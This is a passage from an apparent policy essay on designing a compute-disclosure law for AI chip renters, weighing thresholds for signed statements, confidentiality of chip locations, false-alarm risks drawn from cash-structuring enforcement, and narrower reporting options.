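Signed statements could be a heavy burden for small renters. Renting 64 H100s at $2 per chip-hour costs about $92,000 a month, which many start-ups pay. Raising the minimum for signed statements to 4 million TPP would spare most of them, but each sibling in Example A, at 3.96 million, would then avoid the check. A better way to reduce the burden is to keep the statement to one page and let regular customers renew it once a year, requiring a new one only if their owners or group total change.

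A 2025 FinCEN order shows what happens when a threshold is too low. It required money-services businesses near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200 instead of $10,000. One family business in San Diego said the order covered about 99 per cent of its monthly transactions and would add 14 to 17 hours of work a day. In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking enforcement, partly because FinCEN had probably failed to consider the cost, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Blocks FinCEN’s Border Geographic Targeting Order* (2026). Before choosing a threshold, a compute regulator should publish an estimate of how many customers each proposed threshold would cover.

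Confidentiality matters more for compute than for most ownership records. Rivals could learn from a report when a developer plans to train its next model, and thieves or foreign governments could learn where the chips are. Merger filings are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and agencies can generally disclose them only in legal proceedings. The same protection would suit chip counts, locations and training plans. The names of companies and their owners could be public, so that reporters can trace them as they did with Megaspeed.

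Enforcement of the ban on splitting cash deposits shows the risk of false alarms. The US tax agency seized money from small businesses because their deposits looked deliberately split, and in 2017 a Treasury inspector general found that most of the cases it sampled involved money from legal sources. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. Under a compute law, a regulator that sees a suspicious pattern should ask questions, and it should need a court order to stop a training run or seize chips.

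Narrower versions would be less burdensome. A law could require only large data-centre operators to report their tenants and the tenants' owners. Far fewer firms would have to report, and the law would still reveal most of Example B, but it would miss the siblings in Example A if they kept their chips in small buildings. Adding an avoidance clause to an existing AI law would be even less burdensome, but the regulator would have to discover the arrangement before it could use the clause.

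A disclosure law would best start with suppliers' reports and lasting personal responsibility for the people in control. Suppliers already collect much of the information, and personal responsibility places almost no burden on an honest owner. Advance notice of model transfers is the most intrusive requirement and the hardest to check, so a legislature could reasonably wait to add it until regulators have some experience with the rest.
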